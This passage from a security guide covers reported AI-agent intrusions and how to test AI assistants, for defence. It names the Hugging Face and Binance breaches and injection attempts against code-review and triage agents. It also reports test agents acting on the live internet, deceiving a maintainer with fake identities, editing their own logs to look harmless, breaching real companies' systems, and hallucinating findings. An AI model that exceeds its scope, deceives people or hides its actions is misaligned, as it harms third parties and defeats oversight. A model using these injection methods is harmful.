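Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face concluded from its records that an autonomous agent had run the whole attack. OpenAI, which had the agents' logs, later confirmed that no human had directed the agents. This is much better evidence than CodeWall's statement about Lilli, because two companies with different records reached the same conclusion, and one of them had to admit a serious failure.

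SANS Internet Storm Center recommended treating OpenAI's early account as marketing until others corroborated it, because a story about a dangerous model also advertises what the model can do. HiddenLayer's files and the outside review have since provided some corroboration. HiddenLayer collected the files itself but acknowledges that their contents alone cannot prove where they came from.

OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the case shows what the models could do, but not how often a commercial product with its safeguards on would do it. The weaknesses at Hugging Face were real, however, and nobody had planted them.

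### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using an AI tool belonging to Binance among other means. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

Binance published its first findings on 3 November. According to those findings, as reported in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the campaign began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download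 a coding assignment containing malicious software.

On 20 October the attackers used that employee's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' machines. One of these machines had permission to start new programs on Binance's servers, and nine days later the attackers used it to run a script that began the withdrawals. Transfers continued for nearly four hours, according to iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

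The published accounts do not explain what the AI tool was or how it gave access to the other computers. The attackers may have misled the tool's model or used the employee's login to give the tool ordinary commands. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes Binance's "compromised internal AI tooling", which fits either possibility. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls.

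Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, regards the AI tool as the new element. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, he said the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the infected installer, did not require language models. The theft is evidence that a company's AI tool can help an intruder reach other systems. The published findings describe people running the campaign over several months, so the theft is not evidence of an autonomous attacker.

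### An agent's attack on an AI code reviewer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked public software projects. This case comes closer to one agent attacking another. GitHub hosts source code and can automatically run programs when someone proposes a change to a project. If a project sets this up carelessly, a stranger's proposal can run commands with the project's permissions.

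Sharma (2026), co-founder of the security firm StepSecurity, reports that the bot ran its own code at at least four of seven targets in about a week. It used five techniques and stole a token that allowed changes to a popular project. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) dates the attacks to 21–28 February and reports that the bot targeted projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog, among others.

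One project used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to review proposed changes. Sharma says the bot tried to manipulate this reviewer into adding malicious code. It did so by altering a file that gives the reviewer its instructions for a project. According to daily.dev's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects*, Claude detected the attempt immediately. Tenki, which sells a competing reviewer, also reports that Claude refused the instructions.

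That was a single failed attempt, and the bot's successful attacks show why it had little need to manipulate a model. Tenki also describes a prompt injection that worked in the same month. Attackers put instructions in the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and a Claude-based agent that sorted such reports followed them. The attackers obtained a publishing token and released an unauthorised version of Cline. Tenki does not say that an agent wrote the injection.

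The evidence that hackerbot-claw was autonomous is weaker than in the Hugging Face case. According to Pillar Security, the account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5, but anyone could have written that. The number and variety of attacks in a week fit the claim, but they do not show whether a person chose the targets or helped with difficult steps.

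According to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Datadog's account, the bot attacked the company's public projects twice, and a detector built on a language model caught the first attack. AI systems therefore defended two of the targets, one by reviewing code and the other by looking for attacks.

### How common such attacks are

Published cases of agents carrying out intrusions appear to be few. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the Hugging Face break-in the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, while Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls it one of the first. Attackers have also used agents against ordinary companies. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the security firm Sysdig described a May 2026 intrusion as agent-led after the initial entry.

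Part of the disagreement is about whether an attack counts as autonomous when a person chooses the target, breaks in by hand and leaves the rest to an agent, or when an agent does everything except approve the final step. Only a loose definition includes these cases. Published reports of one agent attacking another agent's model are even rarer. Besides hackerbot-claw's attempt, the clearest example is the CodeWall agent, run by a security firm, that questioned Jack.

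The number of agent attacks that become public is roughly

N × P(noticed) × P(recognised as an agent's, if noticed) × P(published, if recognised),

where N is the true number. If each probability were one half, the public would hear about one attack in eight. The real values are unknown and probably differ between victims. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs and chose to publish its findings, whereas many companies would have neither the logs nor a reason to discuss them.

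The Binance theft shows how much outsiders depend on victims to disclose the use of AI. The day after the theft, two specialists told The National that they saw no sign of AI (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). Four days later, Binance revealed that the attackers had used its AI tool. If Binance had described only the fake interview and the stolen credentials, outsiders would probably have classified the theft as ordinary hacking.

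The count can also be too high, because security firms attract attention by announcing the first attack of a new kind, and an attacker can pretend to be a bot. Wider tallies don't settle the number either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents, but these include faked results as well as escapes from test environments.

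Undercounting agent intrusions is probably a larger error than overcounting them. The agents at Hugging Face were noisy, and hackerbot-claw announced itself on a public website. An intrusion by a quieter agent, or by one whose logs a criminal had removed, would be much harder to distinguish from a human's.

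## How to test an AI-powered enterprise tool

The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited ordinary software flaws, while EchoLeak worked by misleading a model. A company that tests for only one kind of weakness can miss the other. *AI security testing*, part of OWASP's online guide to AI security, therefore recommends combining attacks on the model with conventional penetration testing.

Suppose a company manages supplier contracts for 40 client firms. Its staff and the clients' buyers use an assistant that reads contracts, searches a database of suppliers and prices, and sends email. The company has authorised a test and limited what the testing agent may do. The testers work on a copy of the system that contains invented clients and contracts. As OWASP advises, the copy has the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live product. Otherwise the results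 might not apply to the version that customers use.

### Listing the parts

The testers begin with an inventory.

| Part | In the example | What the testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 40 addresses for chat, search, uploads, history and administration | Who may use each one, and for what |
| Data | Contracts, prices, conversations, system prompts and logs | Which client each record belongs to, and where copies exist |
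| Tools | Contract search, database search and email | Whose permissions each tool call uses |
| Identities | Buyers, staff, administrators and the assistant's own accounts | What each may do, and when its credentials expire |
| Outside connections | The model's provider, an email service and a supplier-data feed | What each can read, and who can put text into it |

The developers' documentation often omits forgotten endpoints, so testers can compare it with the endpoints defined in the code and those in the server's logs. D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo makes a testing tool, recommends looking for undocumented endpoints that bypass the application's standard login code.

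The inventory should include credentials because they determine how far an intruder could get. The UK's NCSC advises companies to count keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The testers then mark every place where an outsider's text can reach the model. Contracts and supplier emails are obvious examples. Less obvious ones are the company name in the database, which the supplier chooses, and error messages from an outside email service.

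### Outcomes that must never occur

A test needs a definition of failure that a program can check. For this assistant, the company might rule out four outcomes:

- Text from one client's contracts reaches another client.
- The assistant emails a contract or price to an address that the user did not approve.
- A buyer's question changes or deletes a database record.
- Anyone except two named administrators changes the prompt layer.

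To detect leaks between clients, testers put an invented product code and an unusual price in each client's contracts. If client A's code appears in client B's search results, emails or chat, client A's data has leaked. The model might leave out the code when it summarises a contract, so testers also search for the price and read a sample of the answers.

Before attacking anything, the testers check that the controls work in ordinary use. For example, a buyer at client B who openly asks for one of client A's contracts should not get it. OWASP recommends this step because without it, testers can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

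### Tests of the software around the model

Checks of ordinary software should come early because they are inexpensive and attackers already automate them. Criminals have adopted agent-based penetration-testing programs such as ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found such programs on 8,105 host machines, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. According to the NCSC, the programs mostly exploit weak APIs (the endpoints and rules through which programs communicate), leaked or default passwords, and configuration mistakes.

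**Login and authorisation.** The testers send a request to each of the 40 endpoints as five people: someone without an account, a buyer at client A, a buyer at client B, a staff member and an administrator. A script compares the 200 results with the inventory. They then create a conversation and upload a contract as client A, and try to read, change and delete both as client B. They repeat the requests with expired login tokens.

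These checks would probably have found Lilli's open endpoints, but they could miss a combination like the one at Jack & Jill, where each step looked minor. To find such combinations, the testers ask what new rights a person could gain through permitted requests, then repeat the checks with those rights. For example, if a buyer can join another firm's account by changing an email address, the testers continue testing from inside that account.

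**Injection through names and values.** Most scanners already test for SQL injection through values. The testers also replace each field name in a request, and anything that sets a sort order, with a meaningless word, such as "banana" in the earlier example. The application should reject the word before it reaches the database. The NCSC advises companies to ensure that error messages contain nothing an attacking agent could use to plan its next move. Hiding the message does not fix the flaw, so the testers check the database log to see whether the word became part of a command.

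If the assistant's model writes its own SQL, the testers also ask it to delete an invented supplier. The database account the assistant uses should not have permission to delete it, whatever SQL the model writes.

**Retrieval across clients.** The testers search the document store with client B's credentials, without using the model, and look for client A's codes. OWASP counts any forbidden passage in the results as a failure, even if the model would not have used it, because the passage has already left the area restricted to authorised users.

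Permissions also change over time, so the testers delete one contract, withdraw a buyer's access to another and then search for both. Copies of either may remain in the search index or in a cache, a temporary store that speeds up repeated searches. OWASP also recommends trying to reconstruct text from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the contracts, because a stolen backup of them could expose what the contracts say.

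To test the prompt layer, the testers log in as a buyer and as an ordinary staff member and try to change the system prompt through every endpoint that accepts settings. They also log in to the database with each of its accounts and check what each one can change. The account that saves searches, for example, should not be able to write to prompts, retrieval rules or the labels that determine who may read a document. An administrator then makes a harmless change, such as adding a full stop to the prompt. The company should be able to tell who made the change and restore the previous version. The testers repeat the edit directly in the database to see whether bypassing the normal approval triggers an alarm.

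**Secrets in public code.** A scanner searches for passwords and keys in the files that the website sends to browsers and in any public code and documentation. The testers check which of these still work and what they allow. If a key works, the company has to revoke it as well as delete it from the file, because somebody may have copied it. The company also has to check the logs for earlier use.

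**Outside connections.** Each connector should have its own identity and only the rights it needs. The testers revoke the supplier-data feed's credential and confirm that access stops immediately, including for open sessions. They also have a simulated feed return malformed data and hidden instructions. Connector software can have conventional flaws, so the testers give it the same login and injection checks as the main application. If the company has no right to attack a supplier's live service, the report should list the connection as untested.

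### Tests of the model and its tools

To test for indirect injection, the testers try each source of outside text separately. They upload a contract as a supplier would, send an email from an outside address and enter text in the supplier-name field. Pasting the injection straight into the model's input is easier but skips the software that splits, filters and retrieves documents.

In OWASP's two-stage test, testers first check whether an ordinary question retrieves the planted passage, and then whether the model acts on it. If the passage was never retrieved, the test hasn't measured the model's resistance. Testers should also place injections in documents that match a question only loosely, because search software sometimes returns unexpected passages. They could also plant a contract that falsely names the company's legal department as its author, to see whether the assistant trusts it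 more.

Some attacks take several messages. A buyer might start by asking about public prices and gradually move to a competitor's prices. OWASP recommends testing long conversations separately, because a tool's resistance to one message does not predict its resistance after ten. The testers also check how the browser displays each answer, since EchoLeak took data out through an image.

To test the limits on tool calls, the testers bypass the model and send calls directly to the software that carries them out. They use a buyer's identity to request another client's prices or to send an email to an unapproved address. The software should reject these calls. A rule that exists only in the system prompt fails this test, because nothing else enforces it if an injection causes the model to ignore it.

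If a person must approve each email, the testers also examine the approval screen. It should show the real recipient and attachment, not the model's description of them. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording or a long series of requests leads people to approve something they would normally reject.

### Whether monitoring notices the attack

The people who respond to alerts should not know exactly when the test will happen. The testers note the time of each step and later compare it with the times of the first alert and the first human response. Hugging Face had several alerts during its break-in, so counting alerts is not enough.

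Conventional tools for monitoring networks, computers and logins may miss prompt injections or unauthorised actions by an agent. This was one finding of a workshop with more than 400 participants, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. David C recommends recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. Failed tool calls are particularly useful to record, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

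The testers can also plant decoys, such as a fake contract or a password that unlocks nothing. The NCSC recommends decoys to give early warning and to waste an agent's time. They should produce few false alarms because legitimate users have no reason to open or use them, but they will not detect an agent that never encounters one.

False alarms matter more for a detector that reads every request. Suppose the assistant receives 20,000 requests a day, and ten of them are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other requests will produce about 209 alerts, only nine of them real. Staff who investigate 200 harmless requests a day may miss the nine real attacks.

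The testers also check what happens after an alert. They use the assistant's own account to try to alter or delete its logs. The response team then has to halt the assistant by revoking its credentials and closing its connections, because switching off one server may leave an agent's sessions in other services running.

### Measuring resistance to injection

Most software tests have a yes-or-no answer. But a model may resist a prompt injection nine times and follow it the tenth, so testers have to measure how often the injection succeeds.

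A test's result depends heavily on who writes the attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In simulated office work, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while attacks developed against that model succeeded 81% of the time. The attackers practised on some of the users' tasks and measured success on others, so they had not just fitted their wording to the test tasks. The same attacks also worked, without being adapted, in simulated banking, travel and workplace chat.

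That model dates from October 2024, so neither percentage describes current products. The gap between them is still a good reason to test with an adaptive attacker. A fixed set of injections is useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned, but it can't measure how well the assistant would resist someone who studies the assistant.

The testers should state how many attempts each kind of attacker is allowed. A buyer with an account might send hundreds of messages, whereas a supplier might get one contract into the system and never see the result. Zhu and Yang model an attacker who can place one text and cannot intervene afterwards. If the testing agent tries 150 drafts on a copy of the tool before submitting one, the report should give both numbers, because a real supplier may have no copy to practise on.

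CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five harmful goals from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Some goals remained difficult even then.

An average can also hide the most important result. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. A company may tolerate a high success rate for the email but not even a low one for the theft. The company in the example should therefore report a separate rate for each forbidden outcome and each source of text. It should also report technique coverage and list the techniques the testers left out. OWASP treats an untested category as a finding.

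A program should check the state of the system to determine whether an attack succeeded. It can look for an unapproved recipient in the outbox, altered records in the database or a leaked code in the browser's traffic. The chat is weaker evidence, because it can report an email that was never sent or show a refusal after a tool has already carried out the request. A language model can help assess subtler harms, such as a biased summary, but people should check a sample of its judgments.

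*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that success rates vary between sessions and depend on whether the attacks suit the application. For example, an assistant that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still reveal a competitor's prices.

### Running normal tasks alongside the attacks

Because an assistant that refuses everything will pass every injection test, the testers also run about 100 ordinary tasks with the same settings, before and after adding any defence. Some of these tasks should resemble attacks, such as a buyer's request to carry out a genuine instruction in a contract. If the assistant completed 92 tasks before the company added a filter and 74 afterwards, the filter has made it less useful, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

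Zhu and Yang caution that a low measured risk may only mean that the agent isn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. To check for this, an authorised user can openly ask for the same action that the injection requests. If the assistant can't search the store, attach a file and send it when a buyer asks, its failure to do so for an attacker is weak evidence of security, because the next model may be able to.

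### How many trials are enough

Suppose the testers run 300 independent trials of one attack and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If an attacker fails in all 300 trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is no more than about 1%. For any *n* trials without a success, this upper bound is about 3/*n*. One success in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

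A bound of 1% per trial is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker may be able to try many times. To show that 150 independent attempts have at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need

*n* = 150 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 8,760

trials without a success.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 30 contracts ten times each, and the wording of the contract entirely determines the outcome, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. Real tests fall somewhere between 30 and 300 independent trials, so testers learn more from many different contracts than from repeating a few.

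An adaptive attacker bases each attempt on the results of earlier ones, so the attempts are not independent. Testers should therefore count a whole search, meaning the full series of attempts, as one trial. With a budget of 150 attempts per search, 300 searches take up to 45,000 runs of the assistant. A company that can run only 30 searches and sees no success can claim, with 95% confidence, that the attacker's success rate is at most about 9.5% per search.

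In every case, the bound applies only to the attacker, the settings and the kinds of document in the test.

### What to give scanners, agents and people

Scanners suit checks that testers can specify in advance and repeat often, such as finding exposed addresses, outdated software and passwords in public files. The 200 login checks need only a script. To test responses to malicious prompts, testers can use programs such as Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's Garak and Promptfoo, which can send large collections of attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues note that these programs require people to write code or configuration files and interpret the output, but the researchers sell an agent meant to replace that work.

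An agent is more useful when the next step depends on the last reply. It can reword an injection after a refusal, follow a clue in a database error or look for combinations of minor flaws. In the example, the company might give one agent no account and another a buyer's account, because they will find different weaknesses. It should also run an agent that can read the source code, because that agent would find a field name in a command much sooner than one guessing from outside.

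People have to decide who should have access to which data. An agent can discover that a staff member can open every client's contracts, but not whether the company intended that. People are also better placed to judge consequences, such as whether a price quoted by a chatbot would bind the company. OWASP says a testing team needs expertise in both AI and offensive security, and should include people who understand search software when it tests document retrieval.

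Srivastava and colleagues cite a report on tests of 100 generative AI products, which concluded that automation increases coverage and that human oversight remains indispensable. This conclusion is drawn from experience and isn't enough to decide how a company should divide its budget between automated and human testing. A sensible check is to have an agent and a human tester each test the same part of the system for a few days, then compare the confirmed flaws.

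Companies without such staff can hire a testing firm. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security companies, launched a standard for testing systems built on language models, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. An independent assessor checks the firm's methods and technical ability. Accreditation does not guarantee that a particular test was thorough, so a buyer should still ask how many attack attempts the test allowed and which parts were not tested.

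### Confirming findings and testing repairs

When an agent reports a break-in, the testers reproduce it before treating it as confirmed. They restore the test copy of the tool to a clean state and repeat the steps, preferably with a different person or program from the one that found the flaw. For a leak between clients, they check whether client B actually received the code planted in client A's data. For SQL injection, they use a harmless command and confirm its effect in the database's log. They save the requests, replies and times so that developers can see what happened.

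An injection that works once may fail on the second try without being a false alarm, so testers repeat it perhaps 20 times and report how often it works. OWASP asks for reproduction rates for this reason.

The same uncertainty applies to testing a repair. If an injection worked in seven of 20 runs, or 35%, seven clean runs after the repair are reasonable evidence of an improvement, because the old version would have produced them less than 5% of the time. If it worked in one of 20 runs, the testers need 59 clean runs for the same confidence, assuming 5% was the true rate. They should also try reworded versions of the injection, since the repair may have blocked only the original text, and run the normal tasks again.

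### When to test again

OWASP recommends testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, and revising the attacks as methods improve. Changes to the product should trigger additional tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version from the provider | All injection tests and all normal tasks |
| New system prompt, filter or model setting | Injection tests, normal tasks and the check on who can change prompts |
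| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Direct tool calls, approvals and injections that aim to use the tool |
| New data source | Retrieval across clients, and injection through that source |
| New endpoint or connector | Login, authorisation, SQL injection and secrets |

A company that uses a hosted model should ask whether the provider can change the model without notice. If so, running a small set of tests every day can reveal such changes. Automated checks of endpoints and public files are cheap enough to run with every software release, while a full adaptive search may be affordable only a few times a year.

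A product can also become easier to attack without changing, because attackers learn new techniques. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advise companies to introduce agents in steps and continually reassess them against new threats. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating defences over relying on a fixed one. The proof doesn't establish how often a company should test.

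### Comparing the official and industry guidance

OWASP offers the most detailed instructions. Its *AI security testing* pages supply most of the procedures for retrieval, tool calls and injection described above. OWASP also publishes the *AI Testing Guide*, a manual of numbered tests that begin with direct injection, indirect injection and leaks of sensitive data. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, which covers the application, the model, the data and the infrastructure, according to Srivastava's article *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, from the security firm SecureLayer7. OWASP still classes the manual as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage.

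The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists the risks that its contributors consider most critical. Testers can use it to look for gaps in a plan, but a plan that covers all ten risks may still miss an endpoint. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP. A security researcher quoted in the announcement (OWASP, 2025) said that agents in commercial use were still at an early stage, so the list reflects informed opinion more than a long record of incidents.

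NIST has several relevant projects, some of them unfinished. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems with a new index for attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. A shared vocabulary makes reports easier to compare, but it isn't a guide to testing. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI assistants and agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still describes these versions as proposed. Because of an executive order from September 2026, US agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", which may affect searches for these documents.

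In October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, which are relevant to testing tool calls and logs. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they include separating what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and logging the agent's actions in a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten.

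MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Testers can use it to describe findings in terms other companies will recognise and to find techniques they have not tried. The agent built by Dheekonda and colleagues automatically labels its findings with ATLAS categories. These labels do not show that testing was thorough, because a successful attack in one category is weak evidence about the others.

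The NCSC's guidance concentrates on design and operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that it tells companies to decide who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it before they deploy it. David C adds that companies should distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. This guidance helps a company decide what to test, but OWASP's is more useful for carrying out the test.

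| Guidance | Most useful for | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's testing pages and manual | Step-by-step tests | Practitioners' experience, with some support from experiments |
| OWASP's agentic top ten | Finding gaps in a plan | Expert judgement |
| NIST's taxonomy and identity principles | Common terms and design requirements | Literature review, consultation and expert judgement |
| CAISI's experiments | Measuring injection | Direct measurements on an older model |
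| MITRE ATLAS | Classifying attacks and finding untried ones | A catalogue of known techniques |
| NCSC's advice | Reducing exposure, monitoring and response | Observed attacks and expert judgement |

The recommendations with the best experimental support are to use adaptive attackers and allow them several attempts. CAISI measured large effects from both, and Nasr and colleagues' retest of twelve defences also supports using adaptive attackers. Arceo and Narsing's experiment supports permission checks on retrieval, and the AgentFuzz study supports enforcing limits in code instead of relying on the model to refuse.

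The case for testing field names rests on how SQL works and on a few real flaws, including Lilli's. That is enough to justify the check, because it takes little effort, but it doesn't show how common the flaw is. Recommendations about decoys, how to rank risks, how often to retest and how to divide work between agents and people rest mainly on expert judgement. Researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without a testing programme to learn whether it prevents break-ins, and no such comparison appears to exist.

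## Keeping the testing agent within bounds

An agent that tests the contract assistant can run commands, use passwords and choose its next step without asking anyone. It could therefore attack a supplier's server, erase live records while testing whether it can delete them, or copy confidential contracts into its own logs. It could also report a flaw that doesn't exist or follow instructions that somebody has planted in the system it is testing.

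### How a target can misdirect its tester

Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, survey the ways an attacker could manipulate a testing agent. They argue that most safeguards for language models were built for chatbots and assume trusted input, human supervision and text-only output. A testing agent works alone, turns its output into commands and learns mainly from the target's replies. Whoever controls the target writes those replies, so a server's greeting or error message could contain a prompt injection.

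Suppose a page on the test server falsely states that a neighbouring server is part of the exercise. The agent adds that server to its plan and runs its usual scan against it. Only the address in the command is wrong. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath call this "policy proximity", meaning that an authorised command and an unauthorised one can be almost identical. A filter for dangerous commands is of little use here, because the agent has to send such commands to do its job.

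The survey sorts the threats into six categories and matches each with existing safeguards.

| Where the attacker interferes | Example | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original training | Poisoned text creates a hidden behaviour | Checking where data came from, searching for hidden triggers |
| Later training | A malicious add-on weakens the model's safety training | Auditing add-ons and training data |
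| Input during the test | The target's reply contains instructions | Programs that screen input and output |
| Memory and retrieved documents | A false note misleads the agent in later steps | Verifying documents and watching for odd changes to memory |
| Messages between agents | One misled agent misleads the others | Authenticating messages and limiting each agent's role |
| Tools | A tampered tool description leads to an unsafe command | Checking each tool call before it runs |

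Rahul Dev T Y and Nath rated how exposed 20 testing systems are to these threats. They judged 15 to be highly exposed to misleading input during a test and the other five moderately exposed. They based the ratings on published designs, not on attacks on the systems, so the ratings identify likely weak points but don't show how often an attack would succeed.

In their survey, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath mainly criticise existing safeguards for protecting only one component each. A check on the agent's memory, for example, won't stop a series of tool calls that are harmless separately but harmful together. They want future systems to check the purpose, context and permission behind each command before running it, and to keep standard records of who authorised what. They do not test these research proposals in the survey.

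Agents can also mislead the people who read their reports. The survey cites an analysis suggesting that some of the successes claimed for testing agents were hallucinated, so somebody has to check every claim. According to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), AI-driven reports began arriving in large numbers in February 2026. HackerOne has since required identity checks before anyone submits to a bug-bounty programme, and it automatically closes obvious spam and duplicates.

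### Planting text to stop an attacker

Defenders can try to exploit the same weakness. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, an experimental system that plants prompt injections for an attacking agent to find. Each injection combines an instruction in ordinary language with a phrase meant to make the model treat that instruction as a command. The defender can use it to mislead the agent or to strike back at the attacker.

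Planted text is not a dependable defence. Mantis dates from October 2024, and many models have since become much harder to mislead. The attacker can also pick a resistant model or set up the harness to filter what the agent reads. The defender usually has to write the text in advance, without seeing how the agent reacts. Even a high success rate may not be enough against many agents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, so a planted text that stopped nine in ten would have left about 70 running.

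Striking back at an outside server like the one the Hugging Face agents used could also harm an uninvolved owner, and it could be illegal because the defender has no permission to enter that machine. Text that wastes an agent's time is safer, though it could derail an authorised test and make the product look more secure than it is. A decoy password is a more reliable warning because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying text.

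### Tests that reached real organisations

An agent can leave its scope without anyone misleading it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 runs in all, including nine of those ten.

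In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to get it approved. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent appears to have mistaken the project for part of its task, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope, but the test environment did not enforce the list. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet or forbidden them to deceive people. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the rules.

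AISI had therefore relied on the models to behave sensibly in situations the instructions didn't cover, and they sometimes failed to. The incident isn't evidence that agents ignored a clear ban. The prompt error only partly explains what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Instructions can also be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look.

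In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In a different test, a newer research model stopped when it realised it had broken into a real company.

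Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly explained the scope would probably have kept the models off the internet, so clear instructions are worth writing. But the people who wrote this prompt believed the environment was sealed, and a clearer prompt could not have corrected the network setting they didn't know about.

### Controls outside the model

The company that manages supplier contracts should enforce the agent's limits with software the agent cannot change. The agent runs on a separate machine, and a firewall outside that machine allows connections only to the test copy and to the service that hosts the agent's model. Testers install the agent's tools beforehand, so it doesn't need the open internet to download them. The test copy delivers email to a dummy mailbox so that a successful injection can't send a message to a real supplier.

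The list of permitted addresses can contain mistakes. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the maker of a testing agent, describes a flaw in the product's own list, which rejected one address for the local machine but accepted another in a newer format. Before each run, testers should try to reach several forbidden addresses from the agent's machine and confirm that every attempt fails.

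A firewall can't control what the agent does at a permitted address, so the agent's rights there must also be limited. The company gives it accounts created for the test that have the permissions of a buyer or staff member and expire at the end of the day, so any password the agent reveals will soon be useless. If the company must test the live product as well as the copy, it can plant a fake contract there and accept the agent's reading of it as proof of a flaw. The agent then never needs to open a real contract.

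Request limits keep a test from overloading the target. By default, pwnkit sends at most two requests a second. Completing 300 adaptive searches requires 45,000 runs of the assistant. At one request per run, that would take at least six and a quarter hours.

A single request can do harm even if the agent is slowed down, so the agent should have read-only access by default, and a person should approve anything that changes data or copies more than a small sample. The approver needs to see the exact command, the address and the number of records affected. On a disposable test copy, the company can allow more changes without approval because it can restore the data afterwards.

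The log should include every prompt, command, reply and approval, and the agent should be able to add entries but not edit them. In the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. Logs may contain passwords and confidential text that the agent has read, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

To stop a run, the company should cut the agent's network connection and revoke its credentials. Sending the agent a message to stop works only if the agent obeys. The company also has to notice the problem in time. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Even an agent limited to two requests a second can send 7,200 in an hour. Some events, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden address, should therefore stop the run automatically.

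After a test, testers delete the accounts, files and programs that the agent created, revoke any keys it found and restore the copy from a clean version. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. Leftovers can also affect later tests, as when one AISI agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

### Contracts, bounties and disclosure policies

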